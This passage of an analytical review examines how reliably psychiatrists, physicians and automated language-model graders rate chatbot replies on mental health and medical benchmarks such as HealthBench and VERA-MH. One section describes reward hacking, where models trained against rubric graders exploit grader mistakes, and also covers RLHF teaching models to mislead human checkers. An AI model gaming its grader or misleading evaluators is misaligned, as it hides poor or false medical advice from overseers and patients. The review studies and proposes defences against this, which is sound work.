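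With the scales oriented correctly, no psychiatrist was strict about everything. C was by far the harshest on boundaries and empathy but the most lenient on harm, where B was the harshest. The overall averages (4.19 for A, 3.76 for B and 3.64 for C) don't show this.

Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement as the average distance between each psychiatrist's score and the mean of all three. In the abstract, they name suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, but in their table, disagreement is slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602. Suicidal ideation follows at 0.598, self-harm at 0.566 and delusions at 0.564, with ADHD lowest at 0.461. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed about as much on psychosis as on suicide. The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD is statistically significant but is only 0.14 of a point on a five-point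 scale. The extreme cases better support the paper's emphasis on suicide and self-harm, since seven of the ten replies with the most disagreement were about those topics.

### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm even if they did little good. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried about safe replies so cold or generic that "the person closes the chat and doesn't try again." C stressed culture and stage of development, and thought a reply that suited one community might be completely wrong for another.

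These outlooks conflicted most sharply on the boundaries scale, where C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2. C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few replies included one. C wanted the reminder because a chatbot cannot determine how isolated its users are or whom else they might consult. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

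Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about values, and that averaging the scores produces a standard that nobody holds. For example, a 4 from A and a 2 from C average to 3, which in the rubric describes a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, although neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way.

### Could more calibration have helped?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement. They argue that the psychiatrists had already calibrated, that the interviews revealed different philosophies rather than misunderstandings, and that discussion can find the right answer only if there is one. They have a good case on boundaries, because psychiatrist C described a clear rule and the scores match it.

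But part of the conflict may come from the rubric's wording. Level 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and adds that the reply oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that sends the user to a doctor without mentioning that it comes from an AI fits half of each description. Two yes-or-no questions, whether the reply includes a reminder that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care, would probably have removed most of the disagreement about what the reply contains. The psychiatrists could still disagree about how much a missing reminder matters, but the developer could settle that openly when deciding how much each question counts.

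The negative alpha for boundaries is also weaker evidence of systematic disagreement than it looks. Jafari and colleagues write that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low, but C gave nearly every reply a 2, whatever score A gave. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4 (96%) and to 169 of the other 190 (89%). The ICC for boundaries is also just above zero (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123), which means that the psychiatrists' scores tended on average to rise and fall together slightly.

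Differences in strictness cannot explain all the results either. On active listening, the three psychiatrists' average ratings were within 0.4 of a point of each other, yet the ICC was only 0.295. Some of the remaining disagreement could be inconsistency in how each psychiatrist rated. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so we can't tell how often they would have given a different rating a week later.

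The replies may also have been too similar for a high ICC, since most of the averages in the table lie between 3.5 and 4.5. The average distance from the mean, which does not have this problem, was about 0.52 overall. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 have an average distance of 0.44, so typical disagreement was a little more than one psychiatrist being a point away from the other two. A difference of that size could still decide whether a reply passes a safety threshold, but it is much less alarming than "worse than chance" suggests.

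The eight scales probably captured fewer than eight separate judgments. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk. In that case, a more detailed rubric would help only if it made raters look for particular things in the text.

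The biggest weakness is that each outlook is drawn from only one psychiatrist. The researchers also knew where the scores diverged when they analysed the interviews, and looked there for explanations. Thoughtful people can usually find good reasons for scores they have already given. It would be a stronger test to ask many psychiatrists about their outlook before they rate anything, then check whether those who share an outlook give more similar scores. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking first, and they call their result an existence proof that needs replication. They also concede that better calibration might resolve some of the differences, although their conclusion rules this out.

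Their interpretation is convincing for boundaries, and perhaps for empathy, where A and C differed by 1.24 points. For the other six scales, the study cannot distinguish principled disagreement from rating habits and noise.

### Why clinicians agreed on VERA-MH

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much higher agreement. They tested VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health for how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Language models played users from ten profiles, whose risk of suicide ranged from none to immediate, and talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 for up to 20 turns. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each of the 90 conversations on five dimensions:

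- whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk
- whether it asked about them
- whether it guided the user to human help
- whether it was supportive
- whether it respected the limits of an AI.

For each dimension, they chose between "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

The clinicians agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77. GPT-4o, used as an automated grader, reached 0.81 against their majority label. A majority label is less noisy than individual ratings, which raises GPT-4o's figure. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as a fourth rater, alpha was 0.76.

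Several differences between the two studies probably explain the gap in their results, but the choice of coefficient is not one of them. Jafari and colleagues also calculated alpha and got 0.147 for all their scales together.

Of the labels VERA-MH's clinicians assigned, 31% were best practice, 34% were suboptimal and 24% were high potential for harm. This range is one reason for higher agreement among raters, because clear successes and failures are easier to tell apart.

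The rubric was also more specific, with clinicians filling in a 30-item form about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts. It settled the dispute between A and C by giving referral to human help its own dimension and placing failure to mention being an AI under AI limits, where it counts as suboptimal with low potential for harm. A clinician who shared C's view could apply this rule correctly and still think it wrong. The alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that clinicians can follow the same rules, though they might not have chosen those rules themselves.

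The clinicians rated whole conversations, and the worst behaviour in a conversation decided its label on each dimension. This gives raters something definite to look for, but a single behaviour can change a label from best practice to high potential for harm. Disagreements between those two labels were the most common kind, making up 27.5% of the 229 cases in which two clinicians chose different labels.

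The headline alpha also combines all five dimensions, which can inflate it. Suppose two raters label conversations at random, without reading them. On one dimension, each rater labels 90% best practice and 10% suboptimal, and on another, the reverse. They will agree 82% of the time on each dimension, as chance predicts, so each alpha is 0. Pooling the two dimensions makes the labels evenly split, so chance agreement drops to 50% and alpha rises to 0.64. Pooling probably raised alpha somewhat in the psychiatrists' study too, where the combined alpha of 0.147 is higher than the alpha for seven of the eight scales. Bentley and colleagues report that agreement varied between dimensions, so 0.77 is not the alpha for each of them.

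The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues, who all work for the company and own shares in it, acknowledge that a shared culture may have raised the clinicians' agreement. Jafari and colleagues, by contrast, had deliberately looked for psychiatrists who differed.

The four models that the researchers tried as automated graders caught between 77% and 85% of the cases that most of the clinicians had labeled as having high potential for harm. So a grader with an alpha of about 0.8 can still miss roughly one in five of the most serious failures. GPT-4o also agreed less with the clinicians when the simulated user was at lower risk or revealed less. Real people often hint at suicidal thoughts instead of stating them, but the simulated users matched their intended level of openness in only 36.5% of the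 clinicians' ratings. On average, the clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5.

### Rubrics can disagree too

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) also got high agreement between raters with a specific rubric. They turned 16 published descriptions of people with psychosis into first-person messages and collected replies from four models. They wrote seven yes-or-no criteria with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Two people rated the 64 replies on these criteria, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, then discussed their differences to produce a consensus dataset for testing automated graders.

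Gemini agreed with this consensus at a kappa of 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. Gemini matched it perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. But a majority vote of the three graders reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply encouraged or embellished a delusion, which takes more interpretation to judge.

Neither human rater had clinical training. Their kappa suggests that careful people can apply clinicians' criteria, but it doesn't measure whether clinicians would agree on the replies, or even on the criteria.

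OpenAI's example reply about hostile aircraft would fail at least three of the rubric's seven criteria. A reply does badly under the rubric if it challenges a delusion, offers advice other than seeking professional help, or encourages the user to keep talking. OpenAI's reply denies that aircraft can insert thoughts, suggests breathing and other calming exercises, and asks what feels most frightening. Yet OpenAI had worked with clinicians on its own standards and published this reply as an example of a good one.

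Some replies would presumably fail under any clinician's rubric. In the psychosis study, a user believed that hostile forces wanted to steal their powers, and Llama advised them to create a protective barrier. But the verdict on a debatable reply depends on the rubric, so two groups of raters using different rubrics can reach opposite verdicts even when the raters within each group agree closely. This gives some support to Jafari and colleagues, since a detailed rubric may only move a disagreement of principle from the raters to the people who write the rubric.

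OpenAI's agreement figures probably fall between these extremes. In October 2025, OpenAI described its clinicians' 71% to 77% agreement as fair reliability, but gave no chance-corrected figure. Pairs of VERA-MH clinicians agreed on 83% of labels, even though they chose from four labels and OpenAI's clinicians chose from two. However, OpenAI deliberately used difficult conversations, so its test probably had fewer easy cases to raise agreement.

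OpenAI reported that, according to its automated grading, the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 92% of difficult mental health conversations. If clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of replies, some would probably reject replies that passed the automated grading and accept others that failed.

### What lay raters miss

*What Users Cannot See* suggests that if developers responded to this disagreement by asking users instead, the users would miss some of what clinicians notice. The researchers collected about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They then measured three behaviours, which they called soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account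 of who or what is to blame).

The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the default replies, but the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies did the opposite. If someone writes that a colleague ignored them on purpose, a reply can comfort them without agreeing that it was deliberate, or it can sound just as kind while confirming that it was.

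Two raters recruited from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies, and 94 members of the public rated those 60 and 30 others. The majority of lay raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked (60%), compared with 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing. Lay raters found the friend chatbot and the therapist chatbot about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer relying on helpfulness ratings would therefore have seen almost no difference between two chatbots that treat a user's grievances quite differently.

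The trained raters were an imperfect standard, especially for endorsing, where their weighted kappa was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), compared with 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing. The 60% also covers only endorsement that both trained raters noticed, which was probably the more obvious kind. Still, single lay raters did much worse, with an ICC of 0.08 for endorsing. The lay raters were also reading about someone else's troubles, and a person who wants to hear that they are right may find endorsement even harder to notice in a reply to their own message.

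The trained raters agreed more about soothing than the psychiatrists did about empathy, where the ICC was 0.204. The trained raters first decided whether a specific behaviour was present, such as naming the user's feelings as understandable, and then rated how strong it was. The psychiatrists rated the warmth and openness of a whole reply on a single scale. The two agreement statistics are not identical, and the counselling study deliberately chose replies with more varied levels of endorsement. But the gap fits the pattern in the other studies, in which raters agree more about specific behaviours than about general qualities.

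### What became of the users

None of these studies measured what happened to people who received the replies. Jafari and colleagues wrote their own prompts, VERA-MH used simulated users, and the psychosis study adapted published case descriptions. *What Users Cannot See* proposes that endorsement could deepen distress, but it did not follow users to test this. OpenAI measured how often its models' replies met its standards, in tests and in real traffic. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe replies in internal tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

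Clinicians' ratings can't easily establish how a chatbot's reply affects a person in distress. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Those clinicians were assessing psychiatric patients, whereas a rater has to guess how one reply will affect a stranger.

Data on outcomes could also settle part of the argument between the three psychiatrists, because they differ in their predictions as well as their values. B expects people to leave when a reply is cold. C thinks users need a plain reminder that they are talking to an AI, while A expects a referral to be enough. A developer could show the reminder to a random half of users in distress, then compare how many stay in the conversation and how many contact a professional within a month. If the reminder led more people to seek help but also more people to leave the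 conversation, A and C could accept the results and still disagree about whether to include it.

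## Physicians' rubrics and the automated graders that apply them

Specific yes-or-no criteria helped raters agree about replies to people in distress. HealthBench, which Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, applies the same idea to medicine as a whole. Physicians wrote down what a good reply to each of its conversations should contain. A language model grades replies against these criteria, so the scores depend on how good the criteria are and how accurately the model judges whether a reply meets them.

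### How HealthBench scores a reply

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It contains 5,000 conversations, some generated by models and some produced by people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI chose them for difficulty. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, attention to context for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test.

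Suppose a woman writes that her father, who is 71 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, hit his head in a fall yesterday and has had a headache since. She asks which painkiller he can take. The model suggests paracetamol, warns against ibuprofen and aspirin, and asks whether he has vomited or seemed confused. It adds that he can rest at home and see a doctor if the headache lasts a week. The grader reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and marks each criterion as met or not met. With an invented rubric, the result might be:

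| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says he needs a hospital check today for bleeding in the head | +10 | No | 0 |
| Warns against ibuprofen and aspirin | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Asks about vomiting, confusion or other warning signs | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Suggests paracetamol | +4 | Yes | 4 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Says he can safely wait at home | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 10 of a possible 28 points, or 36%. Without the sentence about resting at home, it would earn 18 points, or 64%. A one-line reply telling her to take him to hospital today would earn 12 points, or 43%, although it is the only one of the three that gives the advice he needs. In any rubric that adds up points, several small merits can outweigh one serious omission.

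In HealthBench, a reply with enough penalties can score below zero. The benchmark averages the scores for all conversations and then limits the average to between 0 and 1, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, their Japanese adaptation of part of it.

### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its verdicts with physicians' own. Borgohain and Mariathas give its macro F1 as 0.709. To get this figure, researchers first calculate an F1 for each label:

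F1 = 2 × (times both gave the label) / (times the grader gave it + times the physician gave it)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time but would have a macro F1 of only 0.435.

If the grader uses each label as often as the physician does, macro F1 equals (1 + κ)/2, where κ is Cohen's kappa. A macro F1 of 0.709 then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42.

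We can estimate a kappa for the physicians too. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases, a case being one criterion applied to one reply:

- observed agreement: 1 − 0.225 = 0.775
- agreement expected by chance: 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646
- κ ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This is an approximation, because the 22.5% counts any split among a case's physicians, and about 6% of cases had more than two physicians. The calculation also assumes that all physicians mark criteria as met at the same rate. It pools criteria that most replies meet with criteria that many replies fail, and this pooling raises kappa.

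Pairs of physicians in the Japanese study agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments, slightly less often than HealthBench's physicians, but their kappa was 0.51. Those two figures imply that the Japanese study's physicians used "met" and "not met" almost equally often, so chance explains less of their agreement. Their macro F1 was 0.756, as the formula predicts.

OpenAI defends its grader by arguing that it agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. HealthBench reports a range of 55% to 75% for both kinds of agreement. That range is hard to reconcile with 77.5% simple agreement. It may refer to macro F1, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians across the benchmark's themes. If so, the kappas ranged from about 0.14 to 0.46.

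Matching physicians at this level is a modest achievement, partly because the level is low. The automated grader may also make different kinds of errors than physicians do. Averaging partly cancels out different physicians' mistakes, but a single grader can repeat the same mistake on every reply. If GPT-4.1 tends to accept a vague warning as a specific one, it will overrate every model that writes vague warnings.

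The check also covered very little of the benchmark. Physicians made 60,896 judgments, but on only 34 criteria, which describe important behaviours that physicians had agreed on. Nearly all the other criteria are specific to individual conversations, and the figure of 0.709 does not directly measure how well the grader applies them.

Agreement on single criteria does not guarantee agreement on whole replies. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, the grader reached a macro F1 of 0.76 on criteria, but its scores for whole cases correlated with physicians' scores at only 0.54. A model that graded without a rubric did much worse, with a correlation of 0.26.

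Changing the grader can change HealthBench scores substantially. Inspect Evals tried three cheaper models as graders and found no significant difference in how well they matched physicians, so it kept GPT-4o-mini. With that grader and 250 conversations, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.505, compared with 0.60 in the original paper. On the hardest conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of 0.02. The smaller samples and different settings may explain some of this, but comparing scores from different graders would be unwise.

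### Why the physicians disagreed

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagreed in the same 60,896 judgments, made by 186 physicians. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the met and not-met labels, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%.

The small share for individual physicians contrasts sharply with the results for the three psychiatrists, one of whom gave 92% of replies the same low score for boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so removing a few harsh or lenient raters would barely reduce disagreement in HealthBench. They also found no significant difference in disagreement between any two of 26 medical specialties.

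They interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgments, and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. But this residual also contains real differences between replies. If one reply sends the father to hospital and another doesn't, two physicians can agree on how to label each reply, and the difference between the two replies' labels will still count towards the 81.8%.

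The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the residual variance of 0.148 comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance between two physicians judging the same case is half their disagreement rate, or about 0.112. Strictness accounts for 0.004 of this, which leaves 0.108. The other 0.040 or so of the residual variance, a little over a quarter, comes from differences between replies that physicians agreed on. The same figures suggest that kappa within a typical criterion is closer to 0.26 than to 0.36.

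Missing information turned out to matter more than medical uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Conversation | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

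This is plausible. If the woman had not mentioned whether her father hit his head, one physician might assume that he had and insist on a scan, while another might not. When medicine has no firm answer, physicians can still agree that a reply should acknowledge the uncertainty. The physicians who labelled the conversations had also agreed that the uncertainty was genuine, so the second row may omit questions where they disagreed about this.

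Clearer conversations would help only somewhat, because these labels explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

### Errors that no criterion covers

If the reply about the father had recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, it would still have got 4 points for suggesting the drug, and no criterion in the table would have penalised the dose.

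Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, then had a second model, which did not see the rubric, insert one error into each reply and leave the rest alone. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented studies and advice to wait when the patient needed care. Twelve clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked 117 pairs of original and altered replies. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error could change diagnosis or treatment.

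The altered reply most often got the same score as the original. Farrow and colleagues give each pair 1 if the original scores higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered reply scores higher, then average the results. A rubric that could not detect errors would average 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599, about what it would average if it favoured the original in 30% of pairs, tied in 60% and favoured the error in 10%. The rubrics favoured the original in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors they detected worst, although all the reviewers considered them important.

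Better graders would not solve this, since ties remained the most common result with two other grading models. The criteria have to mention the fact that is wrong. In an earlier test with pairs of correct and false medical answers, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39% when Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts.

They also tried two remedies. Adding a criterion for each known kind of error caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also led the grader to flag real studies as invented, especially recent ones. The other remedy splits a reply into claims and searches for evidence on each. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of 380 altered replies whose errors the rubric had missed, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original replies. Nobody checked how many of those claims were false, so the rate of false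 alarms is unknown.

Criteria can also be wrong for the place where the user lives. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, available drugs and treatment guidelines. For 17.7% of the criteria they modified, the verdict flipped when a plain translation was used instead of the adapted version. Repeating the grading without any change flipped 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

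### When physicians could no longer raise the score

OpenAI also had physicians write replies to HealthBench's conversations, with and without help from models. Physicians working alone scored 0.13. Those who started from replies by September 2024 models scored 0.31, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that their edits improved on the models' own replies. When physicians started from replies by the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, they scored 0.48, while the unedited replies scored 0.49.

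The result does imply that, on average, a physician's edits no longer made improvements that this rubric and grader could detect. The April replies still missed about half of the available points, so the editors either overlooked much of what other physicians had listed or thought it unnecessary. A developer therefore can't assume that one physician's corrections will bring a reply up to the standard set by a group of physicians.

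Physicians may still be able to find errors in model replies even if their edits barely change the average score. If an editor corrected a dose that no criterion mentioned, the score would stay the same. If the editor also cut three paragraphs of general advice, the score might fall, because completeness is the largest category of criteria. An average change near zero could also hide many useful corrections and a similar number of edits that lowered the score. To measure how well physicians find errors, researchers would have to give them replies with known errors and count how many they catch.

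The score of 0.13 is an even weaker measure of medical skill. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. A doctor who wrote "Take him to A&E now" would lose most of the points for explanation.

In 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own questions, their paperwork and medical research. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* describes a fairer comparison, in which physicians answered questions in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. They scored 43.7, and GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. However, giving physicians more time does not fill gaps in the rubrics used to score them.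 In the sample that Farrow and colleagues used, HealthBench Professional averaged 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, and its scores distinguished original from altered replies barely better than chance.

### Equally accurate graders, different patients

HealthBench's grader judges replies, but language models can also rate patients, which makes it easier to see how changing the grader affects one person. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to create 880 automated raters. Each rated the same 189 interviews. Lin compared the ratings with the participants' answers to a standard eight-question depression questionnaire, on which a score of 10 or more is a positive screen.

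Lin measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a rater gives a higher score to someone with a positive screen than to someone without one. Of the 880 raters, 540 had an AUC of at least 0.70. Two raters drawn at random from those 540 disagreed on the screening decision for 40% of participants.

Two typical raters show how this can happen. One used Qwen2.5 7B and had an AUC of 0.81, and the other used Mistral 7B and had an AUC of 0.80. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom had positive screens, the first would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30. The second would flag 80 and miss only one. AUC depends on how a rater ranks people, so it does not show whether one rater scores everybody higher than the other does.

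Simply reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between participants accounted for only 10.5%. Each rater's scores for the eight symptoms were usually consistent with one another, but this consistency was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of 0.02).

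Some of the 880 raters were combinations that no clinic would choose. But among 44 that Lin considers clinically defensible, disagreement was still 31%. The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard because it is self-reported and is not a diagnosis.

Lin used local data from 40 participants with known questionnaire scores to reset each rater's threshold, so that it flagged about the right number of people. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement was about which people to flag. A developer who uses an automated grader to pass or block individual replies has the same limitation, because moving the threshold can correct how many replies the grader blocks but not its errors about which ones to block.

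### Training a model against its grader

The checks so far used replies from models that had not been trained on the grader's scores. Grading errors that are rare in such replies can become common once a model is trained on those scores. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to one prompt and a grader scores each against a rubric. Training then makes the model more likely to write replies like those that scored above the group's average. If a reply scores well because the grader made a mistake, training reinforces whatever in the reply caused the mistake, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

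In an early experiment with human raters, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). The training made the models better at convincing people that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with automated graders. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on more than 12,000 medical prompts with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini graded one version, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded another. A panel of three leading models, not used in training, checked the graders' verdicts.

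Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria, judged against the panel's majority. During training, the researchers examined only criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit. The share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Inspect Evals kept GPT-4o-mini as its grader because it matched physicians as well as the other graders tested, so a test of agreement on ordinary replies would not have revealed how easy it was to exploit.

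The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. The invented rubric for the man on warfarin can illustrate each:

- The reply met only part of the criterion. It warned against ibuprofen but not aspirin.
- The reply never stated the required point, and the grader inferred it. It mentioned that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and the grader credited it with recommending a hospital check.
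- The reply was on the right topic but said something else. It discussed causes of confusion in older people without asking whether he was confused.

A stronger grader could not correct the rubric's flaws. When the three panel models judged by the rubric, they chose the reply from the model trained with the stronger grader over the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical prompts, but they chose the untrained model's reply on 78.4% when judging overall quality without the rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

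Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that their rubrics weighted the criteria badly. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that a reply could meet by including something, and under 9% to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. For HealthBench the shares were 76% and 22.5%. A model can meet more criteria of the first kind by writing more, and the trained model's replies became longer and contained more false claims. The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet trained the same model on rebalanced rubrics. Models also judged overall quality, and they may share biases, such as favouring short replies.

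A stronger test of cause and effect comes from Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who planted the grader's weakness themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with a grader that gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing or praise for the reply itself. They then tested the trained models on HealthBench without the bonus:

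| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Normal grader | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The model trained with the bonus for self-praise ended up worse than before training. The models began to exploit the three bonuses at different times, between training steps 68 and 460. They did so sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to occur in good replies, probably because normal training was making it more common anyway. These weaknesses are the hardest to notice because the feature and real quality rise together at first. A fourth bonus, for a particular format, had no such effect on HealthBench.

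One inexpensive remedy is to keep changing the rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and tested it every 20 steps on HealthBench's hardest conversations. The score climbed to 72% when GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, but when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them, it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The two scores would not have moved in opposite directions if GPT-4o-mini were merely too generous by a fixed amount.

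They then left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Late in training, the average score by Claude's grading was 30.1% with half of the criteria left out and 28.2% with the full rubric. On science questions, it was 57.4% instead of 50.4%. But the method mostly slowed the decline. It barely changed the peak on the medical test (31.5% with it, 31.2% without), and the smallest model gained nothing on that test when half of the criteria were left out.

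A developer could do about as well by stopping at the peak. Finding the peak requires a second grader, and the one Yang and colleagues used costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They have the model write replies with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those replies with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training progresses, and in all four of their main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. However, the signal misses what the rubric omits. With the stronger grader, it kept improving to the end of training, although the panel preferred the untrained model's replies when it judged without the rubric.

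## Clinical advice that experts rated well, and what happened to patients

HealthBench scores replies that no patient receives. Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult in real consultations. Two studies of the tool recorded both expert ratings of the care and patient outcomes.

Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most of Penda's patients. When an officer finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medications, AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert pops up and stays until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes every decision.

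Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the AI tool helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a whoosh. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect.

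### What physicians found in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic from January to April 2025. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

OpenAI paid for the study and selected 108 physicians to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians read each patient's history, test results, diagnosis and treatment without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

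| Kind of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These results come from March and April, when Penda was coaching clinicians to act on the alerts. In the first month, without that coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%.

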